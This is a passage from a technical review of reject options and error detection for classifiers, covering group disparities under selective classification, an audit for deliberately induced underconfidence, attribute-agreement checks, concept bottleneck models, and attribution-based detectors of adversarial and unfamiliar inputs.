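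An ensemble wouldn't help if all its networks learned the same shortcut. A novelty detector probably wouldn't help either, since half of the training X-rays have no tube.

The hospital may not notice the problem until the network is used somewhere the shortcut doesn't work. For example, a screening clinic might have 1,000 patients who have not yet been treated, 300 of whom have an effusion. If the network answers "no effusion" for all 1,000 with 90% confidence, it is right 70% of the time and misses every effusion. Signs of which hospital took an X-ray can act as a similar shortcut, as a later section describes.

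Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on real X-rays in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They divided patients by whether they had an effusion and whether a support device, such as a chest tube, was visible. In the group where the network did worst, it was right more than half the time, but many of its errors had high confidence. Raising the confidence threshold improved accuracy there slightly at first, then lowered it. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results. To find such failures in advance, designers need labelled cases in which the shortcut fails, or a way to see what the network relies on.

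### Groups that lose accuracy through rejection

Jones and colleagues explain how rejection can help on average and harm a group. They give each prediction a margin, which equals the confidence if the prediction is correct and minus the confidence if it is wrong. On their scale for two-class problems, a confidence of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a confidence of 1 means 88%. A threshold $\tau$ rejects all predictions with margins between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(t)$ is the share of a group's predictions with a margin of at most $t$, the accuracy of the group's accepted predictions is

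$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}.$$

Suppose the margins in a group of 900 people follow a bell curve centred at 1.5, and the margins in a group of 100 follow one centred at −0.3. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1.

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions: correct / wrong | 840 / 60 | 38 / 62 | 878 / 122 |
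| Accuracy | 93% | 38% | 88% |
| Accepted predictions: correct / wrong | 622 / 6 | 10 / 24 | 632 / 30 |
| Accuracy of accepted predictions | 99% | 29% | 95% |
| Coverage | 70% | 34% | 66% |

Rejection raises average accuracy from 88% to 95%, but lowers accuracy in the small group from 38% to 29%. Most of the network's correct answers for this group have low confidence, so the threshold rejects about three quarters of them but only about three fifths of the group's errors. The small group accounts for about half of all errors before rejection and 24 of the remaining 30 afterwards.

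Jones and colleagues prove that for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, raising the threshold improves a group's accuracy if that accuracy is at least 50% without rejection, and lowers it otherwise.

They found the second pattern on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where networks that predict hair colour use gender as a shortcut. The group with the lowest accuracy started below 50%, and its accuracy fell further as the threshold rose. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting half of the inputs helped all groups, but unequally. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

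The network's lower accuracy for some groups does not fully explain this. Jones and colleagues compared each system with an imaginary one that accepts the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the example above, the small group's accuracy would then be about 65% instead of 29%. The real systems also did worse for the worst group than the imaginary ones did.

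Training to minimise the worst group's loss, instead of the average loss, made the groups' accuracies much more similar. Rejection then improved accuracy in the worst group on all five datasets. The method needs group labels in the training data, so it can't protect a group that nobody has thought to label.

### Making a model abstain on chosen people

Rejecting a prediction can harm people even when it prevents an error. For example, a loan applicant whose case counts as "uncertain" may face weeks of extra checks. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a dishonest lender could cause these delays on purpose. The lender retrains its model to be less confident about a chosen group while still predicting the right label. A confidence threshold then rejects the predictions for that group, which looks like caution.

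In a test on loan data, the manipulation targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted to pay for home improvements. The model's accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the manipulation and 93.7% after it, so an audit that checked only accuracy would not have detected it.

The manipulation does affect calibration. If a model is correct for 94% of a group but reports 60% confidence, an auditor can find the gap by comparing confidence with accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that sorts predictions on labelled reference data into confidence ranges and measures this gap in each range. In the range that contained the manipulated predictions, the gap was 11 percentage points on the loan data and 33 points for a model that estimated age from photographs of faces.

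A lender could also cheat by reporting invented confidence scores to the auditor. The audit therefore requires a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the scores come from its actual model without revealing the model.

The audit works only if the reference data include enough people from the targeted group, and an auditor may not know which group that is. Some networks are underconfident without any manipulation and can also fail the audit. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of misconduct.

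The time and communication the proof needs depend on the size of the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per loan applicant, but an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per face image. At that rate, an audit with 1,000 faces would take almost four days.

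## Checking whether the explanation agrees with the prediction

A network that labels an 80 sign as a 30 may still detect the digit 8 in the image. A system that predicts attributes, such as digits, as well as a class can reject the label because of this contradiction, even when the softmax confidence is high. The traffic-sign system by Kronenberger and Haselhoff works this way.

### The rule and its four outcomes

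The network predicts a main and a border colour, one of four shapes, the digits 0 to 9 and 13 symbols. Kronenberger and Haselhoff specified which attributes are necessary or sufficient for each class. For example, an 8 is necessary for "speed limit 80", and a bicycle symbol is sufficient for "bicycle lane" because no other class has one. The set $\hat{Y}$ contains every class whose conditions the predicted attributes meet. The system accepts the predicted class $\hat{y}$ only if $\hat{Y} = \{\hat{y}\}$, which means that the attributes fit this class and no other.

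| Outcome | Predicted class | Predicted attributes | Classes they fit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Speed limit 80 | circle, red and white, 8, 0 | speed limit 80 | accept |
| Both | Bicycle lane | triangle, red and white, bicycle, uneven | bicycle lane, bumpy road | reject |
| False | Speed limit 80 | circle, red and white, 3, 0 | speed limit 30 | reject |
| None | Speed limit 80 | circle, red and white, 0 | none | reject |

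The "false" row is a made-up example, and the others are from the paper. "None" often means that the image itself is unclear. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020) examined CIFAR-10 images whose attributes did not fit the predicted class. The network detected five or fewer attributes in 75% of those images where at most half of the human annotators agreed on a label.

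### What the check caught

Kronenberger and Haselhoff trained five networks that differ in whether the class and the attributes depend on each other. A sixth network, without attributes, classified 92.20% of the signs correctly. The last three columns give approximate counts per 10,000 signs, calculated from the published percentages.

| Network | Accuracy, all signs | Accuracy, accepted signs | Rejected | Errors | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected |
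|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class and attributes independent (M-FI) | 92.34% | 98.14% | 15.05% | 766 | 608 | 897 |
| Attributes use the class (M-IACD) | 90.75% | 95.33% | 12.64% | 925 | 517 | 747 |
| Attributes use the class and each other (M-DACD) | 92.03% | 95.29% | 10.15% | 797 | 374 | 641 |
| Class uses the attributes (M-CDIA) | 98.04% | 99.35% | 11.72% | 196 | 139 | 1,033 |
| Class uses the attributes, which use each other (M-CDDA) | 97.86% | 99.27% | 10.22% | 214 | 148 | 874 |

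With M-FI, the check catches 79% of the errors but rejects about three correct predictions for every two errors it catches. By Chow's reasoning, it is worth using if a rejection is less than about 40% as bad as an error.

M-CDIA rejects nothing, yet its accuracy is close to that of M-FI on the signs that M-FI accepts. M-CDIA makes 196 errors on all 10,000 signs, whereas M-FI makes 158 on the 8,495 it accepts. M-FI with its check would be the better choice only if an error were more than about 40 times as bad as a rejection. In this experiment, the attributes were therefore more useful as an input to the classifier than as a check on it. Kronenberger and Haselhoff note that the larger network's extra parameters may also have contributed to the gain.

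The paper also reports the accuracy of the explanations, which ranges from 84.95% for M-FI to 89.85% for M-DACD. For all five networks, this accuracy and the rejection rate add up to exactly 100%. The reported accuracy therefore seems to measure how often the attributes fit the predicted class, and is weak evidence that the attributes were right.

### Why a check needs some independence

The check misses an error when the predicted attributes fit the wrong class, which happens for 21% of M-FI's errors and 53% of M-DACD's. M-DACD's attribute predictor receives the predicted class as an input. Early in training it receives the true class instead, so it can learn that "speed limit 30" goes with a 3 and a 0. If the classifier then mistakes an 80 for a 30, that input can bias the attribute predictor towards a 3. In the extreme case, a system could look up the attributes of the predicted class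 in a table. Its explanations would then always agree with its predictions, so the check would never catch an error.

M-FI and M-DACD can be compared fairly directly because their accuracy without rejection is nearly the same. M-FI rejects 490 more signs per 10,000 than M-DACD and catches 234 more errors. Rejecting more signs would catch more errors even if they were chosen at random, but nearly half of the additional rejections are errors. Error AUROC, with ties counted as half, is about 0.85 for M-FI, 0.70 for M-DACD, and 0.80 for both M-CDIA and M-CDDA. The last two networks make far fewer errors to begin with, so comparing their 139 and 148 caught errors with M-FI's 608 would be misleading. The paper gives only one result per network, so we don't know how much these figures would change with retraining.

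Attribute predictions need to be accurate as well as independent of the class. Random attribute predictions would be completely independent, but the check would then reject almost everything. M-FI is also less independent than its name suggests, because its class and attribute outputs share convolutional layers. *CARE* (2022) describes another design, which uses logical rules to connect the outputs of 20 attribute detectors, such as one for octagons, with the output of a main classifier for 12 German signs.

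Even perfectly predicted attributes can't reveal a confusion between two classes that share them. Karimi, Heidarshenas and Edmonson (2022), in *Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability*, count the confusions that each attribute can reveal. If $g$ of $N$ classes have the attribute, it can reveal this share of all possible confusions:

$$\frac{2g(N-g)}{N(N-1)}$$

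With 43 classes, the best possible attribute belongs to 21 or 22 of them and can reveal 51% of the confusions. Karimi and colleagues favour attributes that reveal many confusions and overlap little with the others. Their five best are circle, triangle, black, red and the digit 0. The signs for 30 and 80 have the same values for all five, so a check based on these attributes cannot detect a confusion between them.

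More attributes help with this, but even with colour, shape, symbol and text, some German sign classes differ in only one attribute, according to *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025). Misreading that attribute can turn the description of one sign into a valid description of another.

### Would a softmax threshold have done as well?

Kronenberger and Haselhoff do not compare their rule with a softmax threshold at the same rejection rate. Their results therefore don't show that the explanations were needed, because any score that ranks predictions better than chance raises accuracy if the system rejects the lowest 15%. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 experiment, a softmax threshold with nearly the same coverage removed about 80% of the errors, compared with 79% for M-FI's check. The two experiments used different images and networks,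 so they don't show which method is better, but an ordinary threshold can remove a similar share of errors.

A fair test would reject the 15.05% of signs with the lowest softmax confidence in M-FI and count the errors that remain. It would also be useful to know how many high-confidence errors have contradictory attributes, since the check could catch errors that the threshold misses even if it were worse alone. The threshold also has the practical advantage that a designer can adjust it to change the coverage, which the agreement rule doesn't allow because it only accepts or rejects.

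Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) made a similar comparison on other images in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*. They used the image-text model CLIP with a list of visual attributes for every class, such as "humps on back" for a camel. Their method, ORCA, ranks the attributes of all classes by how well they match the image. If each class has ten attributes and eight of the ten best matches belong to the predicted class, the confidence is 0.8. A second version gives more weight to higher-ranked attributes.

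On ImageNet with a Vision Transformer, the weighted version of ORCA had an error AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.794 for CLIP's softmax confidence using only the class names. When CLIP instead averaged the attribute scores for each class and then applied an ordinary softmax, its error AUROC was 0.808 and its accuracy was the same as ORCA's. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from using attributes to predict the class, not from checking agreement.

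ORCA did better on some confident errors. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the correct predictions on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, ORCA's weighted version accepted 71% of the errors, while softmax confidence with class names accepted 80%. The weighted version also classified more images correctly (50% against 41%), so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the check either.

### Concept bottleneck models

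Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. These models predict the class from attributes alone, which the field calls "concepts". One network $f$ predicts the attributes from the image $x$, and a second network $g$ predicts the class from those attributes, so that $\hat{y} = g(f(x))$. If someone corrects an attribute, the class prediction can change.

Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022), in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, describe three ways to train such a model. In independent training, $g$ learns from the true attributes. In sequential training, it learns from the attributes that $f$ predicts, and in joint training, $f$ and $g$ learn together. Sequential and joint training can cause leakage, in which the predicted attribute values carry other information about the image. In one demonstration that Lockhart and colleagues cite, a model had to classify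 digits as odd or even using only the attributes "is a three" and "is a four". It did substantially better than chance on data that contained no threes or fours. Independent training with strict yes-or-no attributes avoids this leakage.

An agreement check is of little use in a bottleneck model, because the model predicts the class from the same attributes that serve as its explanation. Karimi and colleagues object that if the explanation is wrong, the prediction may be wrong in a way that agrees with it. A reject option for such a model therefore has to be based on how certain the attributes are.

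### Asking people to confirm attributes

Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, add a reject option that takes this uncertainty into account. Their front-end model gives the probability of the class for every combination of present and absent attributes. The safeguard averages these probabilities, weighting each combination by how likely it is:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c) \prod_{k} p(c_k \mid x)$$

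Suppose a model for skin lesions gives irregular blood vessels a probability of 0.6 and dots a probability of 0.9. The front-end gives melanoma a probability of 0.95 if both are present, 0.60 with vessels only, 0.40 with dots only and 0.05 with neither. A bottleneck that rounds each attribute to "present" would output 0.95. Weighting the four cases by their probabilities gives 0.513 + 0.036 + 0.144 + 0.002, or about 0.70, so a safeguard that requires a confidence of 0.90 would abstain.

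It can then ask a person to confirm an attribute. The best one to ask about is both uncertain and important for the class, which Joren and colleagues measure as

$$\text{gain}_k = q_k(1-q_k)\,(p_{\text{present}} - p_{\text{absent}})^2,$$

where $q_k$ is the probability of the attribute, and the terms in the second bracket are the class probabilities if it turns out to be present or absent. For the vessels, this is 0.24 × (0.915 − 0.365)² = 0.073, and for the dots it is only 0.011. If a doctor confirms the vessels, the probability of melanoma rises to 91.5% and the system can answer. If there are none, it falls to 36.5% and the system still abstains.

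The table shows coverage when the system requires 90% confidence. The percentages in the last three columns are the confirmation budgets, which limit how much people review.

| Task | Classifier without attributes | Standard bottleneck | Safeguard, no confirmation | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warblers | 100% | 74.0% | 87.3% | 100% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Flycatchers | 82.7% | 44.2% | 36.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
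| Melanoma | 0% | 0% | 14.3% | 38.6% | 72.9% | 82.9% |
| Skin cancer | 0% | 0% | 36.6% | 37.8% | 39.0% | 51.2% |

On the two bird tasks, a classifier without attributes covered more images than the safeguard did without human confirmation, and most of the improvement came from that confirmation. On the skin images, the safeguard was better even without confirmation. The tests were small. The flycatcher and melanoma percentages correspond to 52 and 70 test images, so each image changes coverage by one to two percentage points.

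The experiment also simulated the confirmations by replacing a predicted attribute with its true value from the dataset, as if people never made mistakes. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues dropped this assumption in a test on bird images in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Their model learns when a person is more likely than the network to be right about an attribute, and defers to the person only then. Once deferring carried a noticeable penalty, being able to defer on attributes gave no advantage in classifying the birds, because the people's answers were too often wrong.

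Asking about attributes can still help in single cases. For a photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass, answers about 5 of 112 attributes changed the model's prediction from a wrong class to the right one, although not every answer was correct. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses disagreement between several bottleneck models to decide when to ask, and reports higher coverage with fewer questions than its baselines on a class of beaver photographs.

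Before anyone can confirm attributes, the model needs labelled examples of them. Joren and colleagues used 5,994 bird images with 112 attributes each, so a complete set of labels has about 671,000 entries. Traffic signs need far fewer labels. All signs for a speed limit of 80 share the same attributes, for example, so a table with 43 rows, one for each type of sign, is enough. The cost of confirming an attribute depends on who can do it. Joren and colleagues point out that a layperson may be able to confirm a red wing but not the species, so their method lets each attribute have its own cost.

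### Withholding the explanation

Lockhart and colleagues let the model withhold its explanation and still predict a class. Their attribute network also predicts the class directly. If its highest attribute probability is at least 0.75, the system predicts the class from the attributes and shows them to the user as the explanation. Otherwise, it returns the direct prediction without an explanation. They tested this on CIFAR-10, where the task was to decide whether an image shows something alive and the ten original classes served as attributes. They removed a growing share of the attribute labels from the training data.

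| Attribute labels removed | Accuracy, standard bottleneck | Accuracy, with option to withhold | Predictions with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 96.4% | 65.3% |
| 25% | 87.6% | 95.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.3% | 95.6% | 11.0% |
| 75% | 50.4% | 95.5% | 0.5% |

Accuracy barely falls, but the model in the last row is almost entirely an ordinary classifier, and such a classifier reached 95.4% on this task. This option also rejects no predictions. When an explanation is missing, the user knows that the attributes were uncertain and has to decide whether to act on the predicted class anyway.

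A model can also withhold individual attributes. In *ReCAP*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) built a system that queries an attribute network about one finding at a time and makes no claim about a finding when the network is too uncertain. Across five sets of medical images, 27.1% of correct diagnoses rested on at least one wrong attribute with the strongest earlier method, compared with 9.6% with theirs. Part of the improvement comes from using an average of two attributes per diagnosis instead of nearly five, which leaves fewer chances for a mistake. The 27.1% also matters for agreement checks, because a doctor who verified every attribute would have found at least one wrong in more than a quarter of the earlier method's correct diagnoses.

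### When the class and the attributes fail together

Designers worry most about errors in which the predicted attributes are also wrong and support the wrong class. Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, produced such errors by making small changes to images that were meant to mislead only the classifier. One network labelled a painted bunting, a bird with a blue head and a red belly, as a herring gull. The predicted attributes changed to "white head" and "white belly", which fit a gull. The image changes affected the attributes too because the system computed them from the same features as the class.

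The attributes did not always change as much as the class. On the bird images, the weakest attack lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 81% to 31%, while a classifier based on the predicted attributes lost only about 20 percentage points. An agreement check could have caught some of these errors. Gulshad and colleagues also used a separately trained object detector to find the predicted attributes in the image. In their examples, it could locate attributes shared by the true and the wrong class, but not those that belonged only to the wrong class. This suggests that a separate network could expose the false explanation, although they did not measure how many errors it would catch. A detector can also miss attributes that are present.

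Training data can link the two outputs as well. In the German data, the priority road sign is the only square sign with a yellow main colour. A network could learn to recognise that sign as a whole and report "square" because of its colour. Kronenberger and Haselhoff tried to prevent this by including artificial signs that combine shapes, colours and symbols in new ways. These signs made up about 39% of their dataset.

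Karimi and colleagues measured how much a separate network helps, using the same 43 sign classes and images altered to cause errors. Comparing a network's predicted class with attributes from the same network caught 62% of its errors on average. Comparing the classes predicted by two separately trained networks caught about 81%, but took roughly twice the computation. Using both checks together caught 92%. The strongest alterations caused 88 errors per 100 images, of which the three methods caught 72, 77 and 86, respectively.

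These results support using a second network, but they do not show how many correct predictions it rejected, because Karimi and colleagues count only the share of errors caught. With 88 errors in 100 images, a system that rejected everything would have scored 100%. False alarms would matter much more on ordinary road images, where most predictions are right.

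## Using attributions to detect unstable and unusual inputs

Checking attributes requires labelled examples of them, but computing an attribution map for a trained network requires no further labels. Several methods use these maps to detect possible problems, without a person judging whether the highlighted parts make sense. Some change the parts of the input with high attributions and count how often the predicted label stays the same. Others detect maps with unusual statistics.

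### Attribution-based confidence

A prediction that flips when a few pixels change seems less trustworthy than one that doesn't. Random changes are a slow way to test this, because most pixels of a photograph hardly affect the label. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, therefore change features with high attributions more often. Their score needs only the trained network, with no training data, ensemble or calibration set:

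1. Compute the attribution $A_j$ of every feature $x_j$ to the predicted class.
2. Give each feature the probability $P_j = |A_j/x_j| \,/\, \sum_k |A_k/x_k|$.
3. Make many copies of the input, and in each copy reset features to a baseline value, such as black for a pixel, with these probabilities.
4. Report the share of copies that keep the original label as the confidence.

Suppose a simple model uses four features to classify a sign as "stop" or one other class. The lead, which is the "stop" logit minus the other logit, is 4 × red + 3 × octagon + 2 × letters + 1 × border − 3, and the model predicts "stop" if the lead is positive. The sign in the table has a lead of 7. To keep the example short, we set only one feature to zero in each copy of the sign.

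| Feature | Value | Attribution | Attribution ÷ value | Chance of a reset | Lead after the reset | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.0 | 8.0 | 4 | 40% | −1.0 | flips |
| Octagon | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3 | 30% | 5.8 | stays |
| Letters | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | 20% | 6.4 | stays |
| Border | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 10% | 6.8 | stays |

About 60% of the copies keep the label, so the attribution-based confidence is 0.6. A second sign, with a value of 1 for every feature, also has a lead of 7, and both signs have a softmax confidence of 99.9%. But resetting any one feature of the second sign leaves a lead of at least 3, so its attribution-based confidence is 1.

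The method assumes that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. This is true of SHAP values and of integrated gradients, which the paper mainly uses. The method also assumes that each attribution is roughly proportional to the value of its feature, which is only an approximation because real networks are not linear. Under these assumptions, $A_j/x_j$ approximates how strongly the output reacts to a small change in $x_j$.

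The recipe also has a mismatch, because the copies reset a feature completely instead of changing it slightly. Resetting "red" lowers the lead by 8, its whole attribution. If the reset probabilities were proportional to the attributions themselves, "red" would have an 80% chance of a reset and the confidence would be 0.2 instead of 0.6. The confidence score therefore ranks predictions by stability and is not the chance that the label is right.

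### What the tests found

Jha and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and rotated the test digits by up to 50 degrees. The score fell along with accuracy. They also tested the network on pictures of clothing and letters, which belong to none of the ten classes. The score was above 0.85 for 70% of ordinary digits, 19% of the clothing and 26% of the letters. A threshold of 0.85 would reject most of the unfamiliar pictures, but also 30% of the ordinary digits. Small networks usually classify more than 98% of these digits correctly, so the network was probably right about nearly all of the ordinary digits that would be rejected.

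Much of the same team had tested a simpler check in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019). An adversarial example is an input altered, often invisibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. The check masks the pixels with the highest attributions and flags the image if its predicted label changes. With 0.4% of the pixels masked, the label changed for 71% to 97% of adversarial ImageNet images, depending on the attack. For images with a printed patch that made the network classify them as a banana, a toaster or a baseball, it changed in at least 98% of cases. The pixels with the highest attributions were mostly on the patch, so masking them removed the cause of the error.

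But the label also changed for 33% of unaltered images. If 10 of 10,000 images were adversarial, the check would flag perhaps 9 of them, along with about 3,300 unaltered ones.

A stability test can reject correct predictions and accept poorly founded ones. A "30" sign differs from an "80" sign in one digit, so the correct label depends on a small group of pixels, and masking them should change the label. The wolf classifier from the first section, which relied on snow, would probably pass the test, since masking a few white pixels leaves plenty of snow.

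### Why adversarial changes leave a trace

Many attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and stop just after the image crosses the boundary between two classes. Near that boundary, small changes to the image have larger effects on the predicted probability. With two classes, a pixel that changes the difference between the logits by a small amount $d$ changes the probability $p$ of the predicted class by about $p(1-p)d$. For $d = 0.1$, this is 2.4 percentage points at a confidence of 60%, but 0.1 points at 99%.

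*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) detects adversarial images by the spread of their pixel attributions. A pixel's attribution is the drop in the predicted class's probability when that pixel alone is set to zero. These attributions were more spread out for adversarial images than for ordinary ones. The detector measures the spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

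The formula above implies that some of that spread reflects low confidence, which a softmax threshold would also catch. An attacker can avoid low confidence by pushing the image further past the boundary, and Yang and colleagues found that the simple detector did poorly when confidence varied across the adversarial images. The full version therefore also measures how much each pixel affects individual neurons in the middle layers, where the image's features have not yet moved as far towards the wrong class. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 adversarial images and their 1,000 originals combines the measurements.

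The table shows the share of adversarial CIFAR-10 images that this version caught when it flagged 5% of ordinary images. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change and lets the attacker choose how confident the wrong prediction should be. Projected gradient descent takes repeated small steps that increase the network's loss.

| Training images for the detector | Test images | Carlini–Wagner | Projected gradient descent |
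|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | Standard attack | 98% | 98% |
| Mixed confidence | Mixed confidence | 42% | 77% |
| Mixed confidence | High confidence | 94% | 98% |
| Mixed confidence | Low confidence | 21% | 23% |

In the mixed-confidence tests, ML-LOO still beat the three detectors that Yang and colleagues compared it with. But the 98% in the first row depends on knowing the attack in advance. A detector trained on standard Carlini–Wagner images caught only 48% of images from projected gradient descent and 14% from a one-step gradient attack.

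Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, built a detector without training it on attacks. For each MNIST digit, they trained a small network to compress and rebuild the gradient maps of ordinary images, then flagged inputs whose maps it rebuilt badly. The average AUROC was 0.96 for the one-step attack and 0.99 for projected gradient descent. However, MNIST is an easy dataset, and the attacks were standard ones not designed to evade the detector.

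Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that an unstable attribution map may reflect the classifier more than the attribution method. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the copies of an image, and noise of at most 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. This supports using unstable maps as a warning about the classifier. It also means that ordinary images can lie in unstable regions, where a detector would reject them even if nobody had tampered with them and their labels were right.

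### Unfamiliar images

*GAIA* (2023) uses unusual attributions to detect images that belong to none of the known classes. Like Grad-CAM, it computes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to every value in the feature maps. Many of these gradients are exactly zero for familiar images, but far fewer are for unfamiliar ones, so the explanation of an unfamiliar image assigns some importance to almost everything.

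One version, GAIA-Z, records the share of non-zero gradients in each feature map. If 49 of the 196 gradients in a 14-by-14 map are non-zero, the map's value is 0.25. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared values over all maps, and a high score marks the image as unfamiliar. The other version, GAIA-A, uses the average gradient of each map, which tends to be more extreme for unfamiliar images. Neither version needs training data or tuning.

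The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method accepted, at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Lower is better.

| Familiar images | Softmax confidence | Best earlier method tested | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.6% | 26.4% | 3.3% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.8% | 74.5% | 29.1% | 69.0% |
| ImageNet | 77.0% | 32.2% | 52.9% | 37.4% |

GAIA-Z was far ahead on the small CIFAR images, but on ImageNet an earlier method did better than both versions of GAIA. The averages also hide large differences. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, GAIA-Z accepted 16% of house numbers but 64% of the photographs from Tiny ImageNet, which look much more like the training images. According to the paper, GAIA works less well on Vision Transformers because attribution methods of this kind do not suit them.

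### Unfamiliar populations

Attributions can also show that a whole population has changed. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) compute SHAP values for held-out data from the original population and for new data, then train a second classifier to tell the two sets of explanations apart. If the second classifier's AUROC is close to 0.5, the model uses the features the same way on both populations. If the AUROC is clearly higher, the second classifier's weights show which features account for the difference. The method needs no labels for the new data.

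An advantage of comparing explanations rather than inputs is that SHAP values are unaffected by changes in features the model ignores. The comparison can also reveal changes that are hard to see in single features. In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of two independent features, then introduced a correlation of 0.2 between them. Neither feature's own distribution had changed, so statistical tests on each feature separately found no difference, but the SHAP values differed clearly.

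They also trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. In the 2018 data, explanations from California were the most similar to the original explanations, and those from Puerto Rico were the least similar. Citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

The result applies to a dataset as a whole, so it doesn't show which individual predictions to accept. It is more useful as a signal to label some new data and reset the rejection threshold, since a guaranteed error rate no longer holds once the population changes.

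### Unusual explanations and wrong predictions

Because SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average output, two inputs with different predictions must differ in at least one SHAP value. However, inputs with the same prediction can also have different SHAP values. In an example by Mougan and colleagues, a model adds two numbers, the first always between 0 and 1 in the training data and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The average SHAP value of the first number rises from 0 to 1 and that of the second falls from 0 to −1, while the distribution of predictions stays the same. In the version in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), the correct answer is still the sum of the two numbers, apart from random noise, so the model is as accurate as before even though every explanation looks unusual.

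A model's accuracy can fall while its attributions stay the same if the right answers change and the inputs do not. If the same kinds of people apply for loans during a recession but more of them default, a credit model will make the same predictions for the same reasons, and more of those predictions will be wrong. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect this kind of change or predict a loss of accuracy.

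GAIA's results are similarly limited because all the unfamiliar images in its tests belonged to unknown classes. The tests don't show whether GAIA can pick out a misread 80 sign among ordinary speed-limit signs. Before using any of these scores in a reject option, a designer would have to measure that score's error AUROC on labelled inputs from known classes, and check whether combining it with softmax confidence detects errors better than softmax confidence alone.

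### When the attacker knows about the check

A detector that catches existing attacks may fail against a new attack designed to evade it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to judge how plausible a claim of robust detection is.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance by which the attacker may change an input. A detector is robust for an input $x$ if it accepts $x$ with the right label, and either rejects or correctly labels everything within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to distance $\varepsilon/2$. Given an altered input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

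1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within distance $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.

The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original $x$, which is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. Any input the search finds is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, so it is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The detector correctly labels every input it accepts in that range, so the classifier's answer is right.

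The search in step 2 would take far too long to be practical for a neural network. The proof still matters because it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that too little data, rather than too little computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. A detector that is far more robust at $\varepsilon$ than the best classifier is at $\varepsilon/2$ would therefore be a surprising breakthrough.

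Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claimed results for 12 of them implied such a breakthrough. One had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10, while the best known classifier reached 30% at half the distance. Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later defeated several of the detectors. The masking check by Jha and colleagues was one of two exceptions. Its published results implied a robust accuracy of at least 30% on ImageNet, which is believable but modest, since an existing classifier reached 55% at half the distance.

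The same arithmetic casts doubt on ML-LOO, which is not among the 14. ML-LOO missed 2% of adversarial images made by projected gradient descent with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, and it flagged 5% of ordinary images. If these rates held for every attack of that size, and the network misclassified 8% of ordinary images, robust accuracy would be at least 85%. The best classifier that Tramèr cites for CIFAR-10 without extra training data reached about 79% at roughly half that distance. ML-LOO's figures are therefore better read as detection rates for particular attacks.

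The theorem does not cover stickers and printed patches, because their size is usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, which is not a true distance, and the step from $\varepsilon/2$ to $\varepsilon$ fails. The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt the high detection rates for patches, but those rates also come from attacks that were not designed to evade the check. Jha and colleagues point out in both papers that attributions can be attacked too, and argue that misleading the classifier and its explanation together is harder than misleading the classifier alone. It is still possible to mislead both, so an ordinary-looking attribution map does not rule out an attack.

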